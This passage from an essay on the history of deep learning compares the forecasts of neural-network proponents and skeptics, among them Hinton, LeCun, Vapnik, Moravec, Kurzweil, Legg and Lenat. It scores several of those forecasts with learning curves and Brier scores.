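More labelled examples had a similar effect. By 2007 the best published error rate on the digit test was 0.39%, from a convolutional network that used some pre-training and distorted copies of the training images. Without pre-training, the same network misread 0.49%, or only ten more images. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland reached 0.35% with a non-convolutional network of several hidden layers, trained from random weights by plain backpropagation. They used a graphics processor and a constant supply of newly distorted digits, which in effect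 gave them unlimited labelled images.

In the same year Xavier Glorot and Bengio worked out what was wrong with the usual starting weights. If a layer has n inputs and each weight has variance Var(w), then near the start of training each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about

n × Var(w)

Engineers commonly drew weights evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. That range has a variance of 1/(3n), so the signal's variance shrinks to a third at every layer, and after five layers to 1/243. The error signal shrinks in the same way on the return trip. Glorot and Bengio proposed

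Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the layers below and above. If the layers are of equal size, the factor becomes 1 and the signal neither dies away nor explodes. The fix costs nothing, since the weights are still random and only their range is different.

In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio tried ReLUs, a year before the ImageNet winner used them. They found that deep networks of these units could reach their best performance without pre-training when the task had plenty of labeled data. Speech researchers also saw the benefit of pre-training shrink. In a 2012 review, Hinton, Li Deng and colleagues from several laboratories reported that six-layer networks for recognizing individual speech sounds had an error rate of 22.4% with pre-training and 23.4% without.

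Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in their paper that they had not pre-trained their ImageNet network because they wanted to keep the experiments simple. They still expected pre-training to help, despite three years of evidence that it might be unnecessary. LeCun later told Mitchell it "was a surprise" that backpropagation worked without pre-training when combined with ReLUs, proper normalization and a few other tricks.

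The proponents were wrong, but luckily their error was to underestimate their own method. Hinton's 2007 diagnosis, that there were too few labels and learning was too slow, holds up well, although the field dropped his cure, pre-training. People with enough money and patience collected the labels, and graphics processors made learning faster. If deep networks had instead needed a further invention that nobody had, the forecast of December 2007 might still not have come true. The belief in pre-training was also useful while it lasted, because it gave researchers a reason to return to deep networks when plain backpropagation had a bad reputation.

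### Pre-training in language models

Learning from unlabelled data then returned to prominence in language, a field its advocates had paid little attention to. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from it. Other language models learn by predicting the next word. In both cases the correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and engineers can adapt the trained model to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. LeCun and others call this self-supervised learning.

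LeCun had campaigned for it for years, but he had focused on video, which turned out to be much harder than text. He told Manyika in 2026 that he "did not expect that its success would be primarily" in language, which hadn't interested him much. He had spent at least ten years trying to get networks to predict what would happen next in a video, because he believed that a network that could do this would have learned how the physical world works, and that everything else would follow.

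He explains the difference by counting possibilities. A language model that can't tell which word comes next can still give a probability to every word, since there are only so many of them, perhaps 50,000. A small black-and-white video frame of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey has

256^10,000 ≈ 10^24,082

possible versions, and no program can list a probability for each. LeCun now wants networks to predict an abstract summary of the next frame and ignore details that nobody could foresee.

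The proponents were right that unlabelled data would supply most of what a network learns, and the information argument of Hinton and Salakhutdinov applies even better to text than to digits, but they were wrong about the procedure. Engineers train all the layers of a large language model together by backpropagation, rather than building it from Boltzmann machines one layer at a time. In 2006 the proponents thought backpropagation alone was impractical for deep networks. The forecast that deep systems would take over language came true.

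### Vapnik's later views

Vapnik did not change his mind about neural networks. In Fridman's interview *Vladimir Vapnik*, recorded after the Go program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players, Vapnik called deep learning a "fantasy" that computer scientists had invented because most of them didn't know mathematics. "Mathematics does not know neurons," he said. "It is just function." He said anyone who studied the equations carefully would see that "you don't need deep learning". When Fridman asked about AlphaGo's success at something people had thought impossible, Vapnik replied that Go must not be a very difficult problem.

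That answer makes his position hard to refute, since he could say the same of anything a network learns to do. His mathematical argument deserves more attention. He appealed to the representer theorem, which concerns the search for a function f that fits the data without being too complicated:

minimize Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

Here λ sets the price of complexity. If one measures complexity by way of a kernel K, the best solution always has the form

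f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

which is a single layer of comparisons with training examples. The optimal network, Vapnik concluded, is shallow.

The theorem is correct, but it identifies the best function only for a given kernel and doesn't help in choosing the kernel. The proponents' whole case was that a machine should learn its features rather than be given them. Vapnik came close to granting this in the same interview. He said that textbooks on learning theory take the set of possible functions as given, although creating a good set is the most difficult part, and he called the result "science about nothing". He accepted that a deep architecture is one way to create such a set, but objected that nothing in mathematics shows it to be a good one.

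He also objected on practical grounds that networks need too much data. He said that deep learning read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy but used 60,000 examples, and he challenged its supporters to do as well with a hundredth as many, or about 60 of each digit. People manage with few examples, he thought, because a good teacher gives them "predicates", well-chosen properties to look for. Someone who knows how a duck looks, swims and quacks needs few examples to recognize one. For digits he suggested symmetry. Neural network researchers had already used the idea. Convolutional networks have one such property built in, that a shape means the same wherever it appears, and Simard had devised a way at Bell Labs to train networks so that slight distortions of a digit would not change the answer.

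Vapnik had seemed more comfortable with large data sets in an earlier interview, quoted at length in *Link*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He described a problem known as "forest", on which 15,000 training examples gave 85% to 87% accuracy and 500,000 gave 98%. He concluded that some good decision rules are not simple, and that in a complex world one should "give up explain-ability" to get better predictions. He said that the generalization bounds he had spent his career on were "O.K." but that better ones would not solve the main problem.

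LeCun could have said most of that. It also seems at odds with Vapnik's side of the 1995 bets, because he had expected people to abandon a method that predicts well but that nobody can explain. But Vapnik was talking about learning in general, and he never applied the point to neural networks.

Vapnik's challenge about digits is still a good one, though he partly answered it himself. When Fridman suggested that people can tell a 2 from a 3 after a few examples only because they spent their whole childhood looking at other things, Vapnik agreed at least that "you must know something more than digits". Hinton and LeCun had given much the same reason for training a network on unlabelled images before labelled ones.

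## When neural networks would win

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio said which method would win but rarely said when. Hinton and Salakhutdinov came closest to a date when they wrote that deep autoencoders had needed fast enough computers, big enough data sets and good enough starting weights. Someone who knew in 1995 how far off the first two were could have estimated the date roughly, but neither man seems to have tried. Most of the dated forecasts came from people outside their circle.

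### Two forecasts in *Wired*

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Two searches of it for neural networks found only two forecasts, both from the magazine *Wired* in 1994. A third match, an Elon University entry from 1995, compares the internet to a neural network. These searches were far from exhaustive, because the archive is about networked communications and proponents may have named dates in uncatalogued panel discussions or grant applications.

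Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design, said in an interview that Elon University has on record that neural networks were "not going to take over the entire world in five years". He added that anyone fighting an entrenched technology has to pick jobs where the new one has a small edge. He was right. By 1999 neural networks were reading checks, where they had such an edge, and most machine learning researchers had given up on them. But the forecast was cautious, and it would also have been right if neural networks had never won.

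The writer Michael Gruber was bolder but gave no date. In the other Elon University entry, he predicted that the next big jump in computing would take its inspiration from biology and might come from process control, which is used to run chemical plants. He expected the new computers to be like dogs, trainable but with some built-in instincts. He was right that people would train the machines rather than program every step, but wrong that digital computers would struggle to pick a face from a crowd however powerful they became. The networks that now recognize faces run on digital chips and came out of research on images and speech, not chemical engineering.

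### De Garis's billion neurons

Hugo de Garis led a group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he promised an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001.

De Garis planned to grow it inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each repeatedly update their state based on their own state and their neighbours'. Signals travel along a trail of cells and make the end of the trail extend, turn or split. Where two trails collide, they can form a connection. The program tried many sequences of growth signals, kept the ones whose networks performed best, and bred new sequences from them, rather than using backpropagation. He expected to assemble tens of thousands of these small networks into a brain.

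He wrote that the breakthrough was less than a year away, or at most a few years. In the same paper, he admitted that a billion neurons by 2001 would probably require a machine with nanoscale electronics, which nobody had built. In a 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he still expected to finish on time, and he predicted a trillion-dollar industry in brain-like computers within 20 years. By 1999, *ATR's Artificial Brain Project* described a billion neurons as the "original aim" and planned for at most 40 million, 4% of the target, to control a robot kitten. A technical report, *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, gives the same limit, with 32,000 modules of roughly 1,000 neurons each.

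*The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) quotes de Garis's account of his move to Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels that bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. At first the machine often cut off the building's electricity. Once it was working, Starlab fell behind on the payments, and the machine's designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis had seen it run for about a month. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001.

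He blamed his boss and the designer, and the bankruptcy was certainly bad luck. But he had cut the target by a factor of 25 two years earlier, and the machine in Brussels could hold only about 100 million neurons. There was also no trillion-dollar industry in brain-like computers in 2017. His failure is weak evidence about backpropagation, since he didn't use it, but it shows how far off a forecast can be when the forecaster controls the project.

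### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the amount of computing a brain does. In Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he used the retina as his unit of measurement, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

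1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need about 10¹⁴. He then plotted the cost of 150 computers built since 1900, extended the curve, and concluded that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

Moravec had been making such estimates for over 20 years. He set out how they had changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

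| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

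The 1974 forecast failed because nobody paid for the project. The next forecast was more accurate than it seems, since by his own account the best supercomputers of 1998 could do a trillion calculations per second. But by then he had raised his estimate of what a brain needs by a factor of 100. If computers double in speed every 18 months, that increase alone delays the predicted date by ten years.

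Moravec's later hardware forecasts were good and, if anything, too cautious. According to Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10¹³ operations per second at the end of 2009, more than ten years before the first of Moravec's two dates for a $10,000 machine. In the early 2020s a graphics card costing between one and two thousand dollars came close to 10¹⁴. The comparison is slightly generous to him, because graphics cards reach these speeds only on highly repetitive arithmetic such as matrix multiplication, though such arithmetic makes up most of the computation in neural networks.

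In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots to start rivalling people by 2050, which allowed 20 years or more for the programs to catch up with the hardware. He didn't forecast that neural networks in particular would win, but he noticed in 1998 that learning took over as computers got faster. Programs for reading printed text used hand-built features when computers ran at 10 million instructions per second, and the best ones learned everything from examples once speeds had passed 100 million. He also expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on big computers with large data sets, then copy the results into smaller machines. Companies now do much the same with neural networks.

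The inventor Ray Kurzweil also relied on the falling cost of computing, but he did mention neural networks. A forum comment titled *Predicting that self-driving cars would occur in ten years* quotes his prediction in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that there would be "increasing interest" in massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms by 2009. This was about right for neural networks, though the commenter dismissed it with "Meh?". Reviewers had begun accepting papers on them in 2007 or 2008, and speech researchers were getting good results by 2009. Kurzweil also predicted that both methods would be "in wide use" by 2019. Neural networks were widely used by then, but genetic algorithms, which breed solutions much as de Garis did, remained a specialized tool.

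A commenter on the forum post *Assessing Kurzweil* thinks that people in 1999 would have dismissed Kurzweil's forecast for 2019, and that no one could have reached it by extrapolating the progress of that era's translation and speech programs. That seems right, and it supports reasoning from hardware. But Kurzweil named two methods and only one succeeded, so he had no special insight into which would.

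Many of his other forecasts fared worse, though he rated them higher than outside assessors did. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) correct or "essentially correct", a label for those he thought were only a few years late. In another self-assessment of the same book, he counted 108 predictions and put 102 in those two classes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that outside assessors found his forecasts for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong, and more than half of those for 2019 strongly wrong.

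Kurzweil also expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power between 2020 and 2025, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported in 1999. He was nearly right if Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power is used. His date for human-level machine intelligence is 2029, so nobody can judge that forecast yet. The jacket text of *The Singularity is Nearer* traces it to his 1999 book.

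### Shane Legg's distribution

Legg came closest to a proper forecast of when learning machines would succeed. At the end of 2009 he was a computational neuroscience researcher at University College London, and he later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He wrote that for ten years he had predicted that roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2025. When he tried to be more precise, his most likely year was still 2025, but his average was 2028. He put a 90% probability on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

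Legg (2011) kept these figures and described their shape as log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. That is enough to work out the rest. Measure time in years from the end of 2011, so that the most likely value, or mode, is 13 and the mean is 16. For a log-normal curve with parameters μ and σ,

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives 16/13 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ² is about 0.14. The median is then 13 × e^0.14, or about 15 years. In 2011, Legg in effect gave human-level AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

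By Shane Legg's own reckoning, AGI hasn't arrived. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes an interview in which he gave even odds that an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do would exist by 2028. The year he considered most likely in his 2011 forecast has therefore passed without it, but about half of the forecast's probability falls on years still to come. Because it could still prove right, the forecast is better than almost any other from the period.

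His nearer-term forecasts came true slightly late. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by about 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a bit less than half of that on the standard test, and another passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. In 2011 he predicted that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Commenters on the forecast noted that by the deadline researchers had built separate systems with each of these abilities but hadn't combined them. One pointed to Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. It came out in 2022, more than two years late, and couldn't process sound.

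Legg was less accurate about how it would happen. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarizes a talk in which Legg based his case on petaflop desktop computers, powerful algorithms related to deep belief networks, and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. In his blog post, Legg guessed that deep belief networks and several similar methods would do the job of the brain's cortex within ten years. Deep networks did become good enough to suggest something like that, but engineers had abandoned most of the methods on his list, and neuroscience contributed much less than he expected.

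Critics attacked both Legg's reasoning and his confidence. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, argued that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, so faster computers and better algorithms would not be enough to match it soon. That argument has held up less well than Legg's date, because the systems that have come closest to human intelligence are algorithms running on fast computers. Carl Shulman made a better objection in the comments on Legg's post. He said that if other people with similar knowledge had very different estimates, Legg needed a good explanation for putting 90% on an 18-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

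In 2023 the essayist Gwern Branwen judged that everybody except Legg, including Branwen himself, had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things. In 2008 Branwen thought it obvious that networks must work eventually, since brains are networks, but the best results anyone could show him were on simple handwritten digits. "Everybody" is too strong, because most proponents never named a date that could turn out wrong. Branwen also thinks that Moravec downplayed training, which is a little harsh on Moravec, who in 1998 described training on big factory computers. But Branwen is right that hardly anyone in 2008 expected networks to dominate within a few years.

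### The learning-curve method

Jackel and Vapnik had a tool for quantitative forecasts, which they had helped develop a little over a year before their bets. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) addressed how to choose which of several classifiers to train on a full database when training took weeks. Training them all on a small sample and keeping the best can select the wrong one, because their ranking can change as the amount of data grows. In the paper's opening sketch, the best classifier at 10,000 examples falls behind once there are more than 15,000.

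The method assumes that with n training examples

test error = a + b/n^α
training error = a − b/n^α

so the two errors approach a common value a, which no amount of extra data will remove. Adding the equations gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/n^α. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the difference between the errors is a straight line with slope −α. An engineer can therefore measure both errors at a few small sample sizes, draw the lines and read off the error at a large one.

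Suppose a network trained on 12,000 digits misreads 4% of new digits and 1% of the training set. Then a is 2.5%, and the part of the test error that more data can remove is 1.5 points. Training on 60,000 digits would divide that part by 5^α. Cortes and colleagues cite theoretical work that puts α between ½ and 1, so the 1.5 points should shrink to between 0.30 and 0.67, and the test error should fall to between 2.8% and 3.2%. Measuring the error at several training-set sizes would settle α.

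The paper's real example used the same two sample sizes. The team had added feature detectors to LeNet, and after training on 12,000 digits the new version was clearly going to beat the old one. They wanted to know by how much, because training it on all 60,000 would take three weeks. From three measurements, they predicted that its test error would be less than half the old network's. After the full training, the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

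This worked impressively, and Jackel and Vapnik could agree on it without agreeing about bounds. But n counts examples, not years. To get a date, one also has to know how fast data sets will grow. If they double every T years, the removable part of the error halves every

T/α years

If T is two years and α is ½, that takes four years. Nobody in 1995 could have known T for photographs, because the number of labelled photographs depended on whether somebody decided to label them. ImageNet was one group's project, and it might have come five years later or not at all.

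Each curve also applies to only one network design. When both versions of LeNet were trained on 60,000 digits, the new one still made less than half as many errors because of its design, an improvement that couldn't have been predicted from the old network's curve alone. A curve for one task is of little use for predicting performance on another. Cortes and colleagues found that harder tasks tended to have both a higher a and a smaller α, and no theory explained the connection. Bad labels limit accuracy too, and Cortes and Jackel patented a way to determine that limit.

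SVMs won on Caltech-101 but lost on ImageNet, which looks at least partly like the crossing curves in the 1993 sketch. Skeptics might still have used the method to predict this reversal by plotting both curves at a few hundred photographs per category, if they had had that many photographs and a computer fast enough to use them.

### Hinton's diagnosis as a forecast

Hinton's explanation of the failures of the 1990s suggests another way to get a date. In his 2012 lecture he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Take 1,000 as the gap in speed. If speed doubles every 18 months, the time needed to close the gap is

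1.5 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 15 years

which takes us from 1995 to 2010. That is between the first strong results in speech recognition and the ImageNet victory, so it looks like an excellent forecast.

But in *A brief history of deep learning*, Gao attributes different figures to Hinton, with computers millions of times too slow and data sets thousands of times too small. Gao's slides are second-hand, so Hinton's own lecture is the better source for what he thought in 2012. If computers were a million times too slow, the same calculation gives 30 years, or 2025. Every tenfold change in the estimated gap moves the date by five years.

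The date also depends on the doubling time. Moravec wrote that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and apparently every 12 months in the late 1990s. Graphics cards then improved even faster. Moravec put the expensive workstations of the mid-1990s at about 10⁸ instructions per second, and Legg put a good desktop machine at the end of 2009 at about 10¹³. The units aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value the figures imply a doubling roughly every ten and a half months.

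| Doubling time | If computers were 1,000 times too slow | If they were a million times too slow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2015 | 2035 |
| 18 months | 2010 | 2025 |
| 12 months | 2005 | 2015 |
| 10.5 months | 2004 | 2012 |

The larger gap gives exactly the right year at the pace of graphics cards, and the smaller gap gives roughly the right year at the traditional pace. Anyone who knows the answer can choose the gap and pace that fit, but a forecaster in 1995 would have had a range of more than 30 years and no way to estimate the gap, because people learn how much computing a network needs by building one that works.

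The use of graphics cards to train neural networks would also have been hard to foresee, because manufacturers had designed the cards for video games. Legg mentioned a paper in which graphics cards trained large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors did. At one doubling every 18 months, that speedup equals about ten years of progress.

Hinton's figure for data, "hundreds of times too small", is easier to check, but it also depends on the starting point. The 2012 winner trained on 1.3 million photographs. That is roughly 180 times the 7,291 digits used for LeCun's 1989 network, which more or less fits Hinton's figure, but only about 22 times the 60,000 digits used for LeNet-5.

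Gao also lists two mistakes researchers had made, setting the starting weights badly and using the wrong response curve. Neither follows a trend that could be extrapolated. Someone could have found Glorot and Bengio's better starting weights in 1995, and networks might then have needed less computing power, which would have narrowed the gap. Hinton's diagnosis is probably correct about what went wrong, but using it to make a forecast would have required numbers that nobody had.

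### The ten-year revival

Proponents needed faster computers, but they also had to persuade people. LeCun told Mitchell that the campaign he, Hinton and Bengio had begun around 2003 to revive neural networks "took about ten years". He said this in hindsight and didn't claim to have expected ten years at the start. He said the result exceeded their wildest dreams, so they were probably not counting on it.

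Some of the delay was social. In 2007 the NIPS organizers refused the group's request for an official workshop on deep learning, so the group held a "pirate" workshop with Canadian funding, and hundreds of people came. LeCun regards it as the real start of the revival, because from then on there were enough interested researchers to review one another's papers. He compares a research community to a network stuck in a deep local minimum, because its members dismiss contrary evidence until it becomes overwhelming and then change their minds all at once.

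Computer vision adopted neural networks abruptly. LeCun says the field's main conference went from rejecting any paper that used them in 2012 to rejecting any that didn't by 2014. He is exaggerating, but even a forecaster who predicted computing speed perfectly would have had to guess how long reviewers would resist neural networks.

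## Were the proponents better calibrated than the skeptics?

A forecaster can be right more often than not and still be badly calibrated. If someone gives 99% to each of his hunches and 60% of them come true, he is far too confident, while a colleague who gives the same hunches 60% is perfectly calibrated. Comparing the calibration of proponents and skeptics therefore requires their probabilities, and almost nobody on either side stated any. Legg did, but his range for human-level AI runs to 2036, so it cannot be fully assessed yet.

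How hard someone works on an idea is weak evidence of how likely they think it is to succeed. Douglas Lenat spent some 40 years on Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance" of dramatically changing how the world works, and advising those who do to take it. If he meant those numbers, he spent his career on a project he thought had at least a 90% chance of failing. Hinton and LeCun may have felt the same about neural networks in 1998. Their persistence shows that they thought success would be very valuable, which is compatible with thinking it unlikely.

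Vapnik's lasting opposition to neural networks doesn't show how well calibrated the skeptics were either. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) describes a discussion in which he acknowledged that deep learning performed impressively on practical problems. But he said that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who always appears as brute force, and that deep learning had the flavor of brute force. No test result could have changed his mind about that, so we can't infer from it what he expected to happen.

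### Scoring the two wagers

The Brier score compares stated probabilities with events. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists two things that lower the score. One is calibration, and the other is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

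Jackel and Vapnik didn't write down probabilities, but we can suppose that Jackel saw a 70% chance of an adequate theory by 2000 and a 70% chance that people would still be using the networks in 2005, and that Vapnik gave each a 30% chance. No adequate theory had appeared by 2000, and people were still using the networks in 2005.

| | Theory by 2000 (no) | Use in 2005 (yes) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
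| **Jackel, 70% twice** | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| **Vapnik, 30% twice** | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| **Anyone, 50% twice** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two men tie, and both do worse than someone with no opinion. The same happens at any level of confidence. If Jackel gives p to both events and Vapnik gives 1 − p to both, their scores are

Jackel: [p² + (1 − p)²] / 2
Vapnik: [(1 − p)² + p²] / 2

which are the same two terms in a different order. Both come to ¼ + (p − ½)², so the surer the men were, the worse they both did. At 90% and 10%, each would have scored 0.41.

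Jackel and Vapnik would no longer be tied if Jackel was surer of one event than of the other. If he gave 60% to a theory and 90% to continued use, and Vapnik gave 40% and 10%, Jackel would score 0.185 and Vapnik 0.485. When their probabilities for each event add up to 100%, as here, the gap always equals the difference between Jackel's two probabilities, in this case 0.30. It would have been natural for Jackel to feel safer betting that somebody would keep using a working method than betting on a breakthrough within five years, so he may well have been the better forecaster. This is a guess, because nobody recorded their probabilities.

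Two bets could not have measured calibration even if he had recorded them. Someone who says 70% twice can be right never, once or twice, so his hit rate cannot come out at 70%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would be right exactly once with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, and a person tossing a coin would be right exactly once half the time. One success out of two hardly distinguishes them. To pin down the hit rate on 70% forecasts to within about 10 percentage points, one needs roughly

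(0.7 × 0.3) / 0.05² = 84

independent forecasts.

### Two decades, two answers

Even without probabilities, we can compare what the two sides expected. The proponents were right about the method and about the conditions it needed to succeed. Being right about the conditions is more impressive, because loyalty can lead someone to support the right method but is unlikely to help them identify what it lacks. The successes between 2006 and 2012 depended on all three conditions that Hinton and Salakhutdinov named: enough computing power, enough data and good starting weights.

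Against that, the proponents gave few dates and no probabilities, and forecasts without a deadline, like LeCun's of December 2007, could not have failed.

The skeptics were right about the decade after 1995. Training sets were too small for most tasks, as Geman and his colleagues had warned, and most researchers in Vapnik's field did turn to other methods. But the skeptics later went wrong by holding on to the same opinions. In 2011, reviewers were still defending hand-designed features, although speech recognition was already switching to neural networks.

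Imagine asking both sides, once in 1995 and again in 2005, whether neural networks would be the leading method in machine perception ten years later. The answers turned out to be no and yes. A believer who said 80% both times scores

(0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.34

and a skeptic who said 20% both times scores 0.34 as well. Someone who said 20% in 1995 and had moved to 60% by 2005 scores 0.10, far better than either. Now add the same question for 2015, when the answer was again yes. The believer's average improves to 0.24 and the skeptic's worsens to 0.44. So the ranking depends on when one stops counting, and most people who tell this story started counting after 2012.

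### Survivorship and hindsight

Hinton made the bets widely known 17 years after the handshake, when his own side was winning. In *The ups and downs of back propagation* he introduced the document as a chance to see what people had believed and "how wrong they were". His account isn't necessarily false, but he chose what to include.

Researchers had a similar dispute in the 1960s about the perceptron, an early network with one layer of learned weights. According to the official history, its critics proved that further progress was impossible and that the field had to abandon the approach. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this account owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had the funding and the authority, and that it changed again after networks revived in the late 1980s. His thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research*, takes up the idea that the losing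 side of a scientific controversy finds it increasingly hard to keep its arguments plausible once others consider the matter closed. The skeptics of the 1990s are now in that position, and some of their arguments, such as the one about training sets, were better than they look today.

Selection also affects which forecasts survive at all. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two biases towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts in AI, and publishers are more likely to print optimistic predictions. Survivorship adds a third problem, and a rough calculation shows its size. Suppose that ten rival approaches compete, that the advocates of each give it a 90% chance of winning, and that one wins. The advocates as a group score

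(0.1² + 9 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.73

which is terrible. But a historian who interviews only the winners finds people who said 90% and were right, for a score of 0.01.

### Cyc and the Fifth Generation

Some advocates of rival approaches to neural networks were just as sure, and some of them named dates. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) explained why he thought learning programs always stalled. He argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows very little can learn only slowly. His remedy was to write down the tens of millions of facts that newspaper writers assume their readers know. His knowledge base, Cyc, had about half a million entries in 1989, and he expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. Around then, he predicted, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, partly by reading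 online texts. He gave the exact date, September 1, 1994, as a joke, but he was serious about the year.

Cyc's final total was about 30 million assertions, after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, according to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025). If an assertion is roughly the same as an entry, Cyc never reached the 50 million that Lenat had planned for 1994. The breakthrough didn't come either. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk from 2006 or later, Lenat said that computers still lacked common sense, that this was finally changing, and that he would set out a realistic timetable.

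It is hard to say how confident Lenat ever was, because his own statements support different answers. Lenat (1995) recalled starting the project in 1984 with "little chance of success". If that meant 5%, his Brier score is an excellent 0.0025. If his 1989 forecast meant 90%, his score is a much worse 0.81.

Japan's Fifth Generation project also had a deadline. It began in 1982 as a ten-year national programme, and *Aim of the Project* states its central bet, that future computers would work mainly by drawing logical inferences from stored knowledge. In a June 1992 evaluation, Ehud Shapiro, who had followed the project from the start, quoted its goal as he had understood it ten years earlier, which was to build hardware and software suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade (Shapiro, 1992). The same month, *The New York Times*, in a story that San José State University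 reproduces, described the effort as "fizzling to a close". The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, recalled that critics had once called it reckless and now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

An outsider in 1990 would have had trouble choosing between Lenat and LeCun by their confidence alone. Lenat had encouraging data, since each new fact was taking less work to enter than the last, but this was a sign of progress inside the project. LeCun's test errors were a much better reason to believe him because anyone could check them, though they didn't show how long the rest of the work would take.

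In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) similarly found from case studies that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment.

### How often long-range forecasts come true

Studies of past technology forecasts provide a standard for judging the proponents, though the hit rates they report vary enormously. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little, if at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, so a skeptic's position is not necessarily safer because it sounds cautious.

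Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) covers 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti had ten experts grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about 2020. Accuracy averaged 76% overall, 87% for information technologies, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. Yet they cite a study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded.

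Most of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology existed anywhere by 2020, however early it had arrived, and they gave partial credit. They also removed the forecasters' caveats. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date.

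Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts from government reports, think tanks and similar sources. By this rule, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded, and the rate for technology was 37%. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. This comparison is limited because half of the 80 trend forecasts were about the growth of cities, and all 61 expert forecasts came from a single document. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten years ahead.

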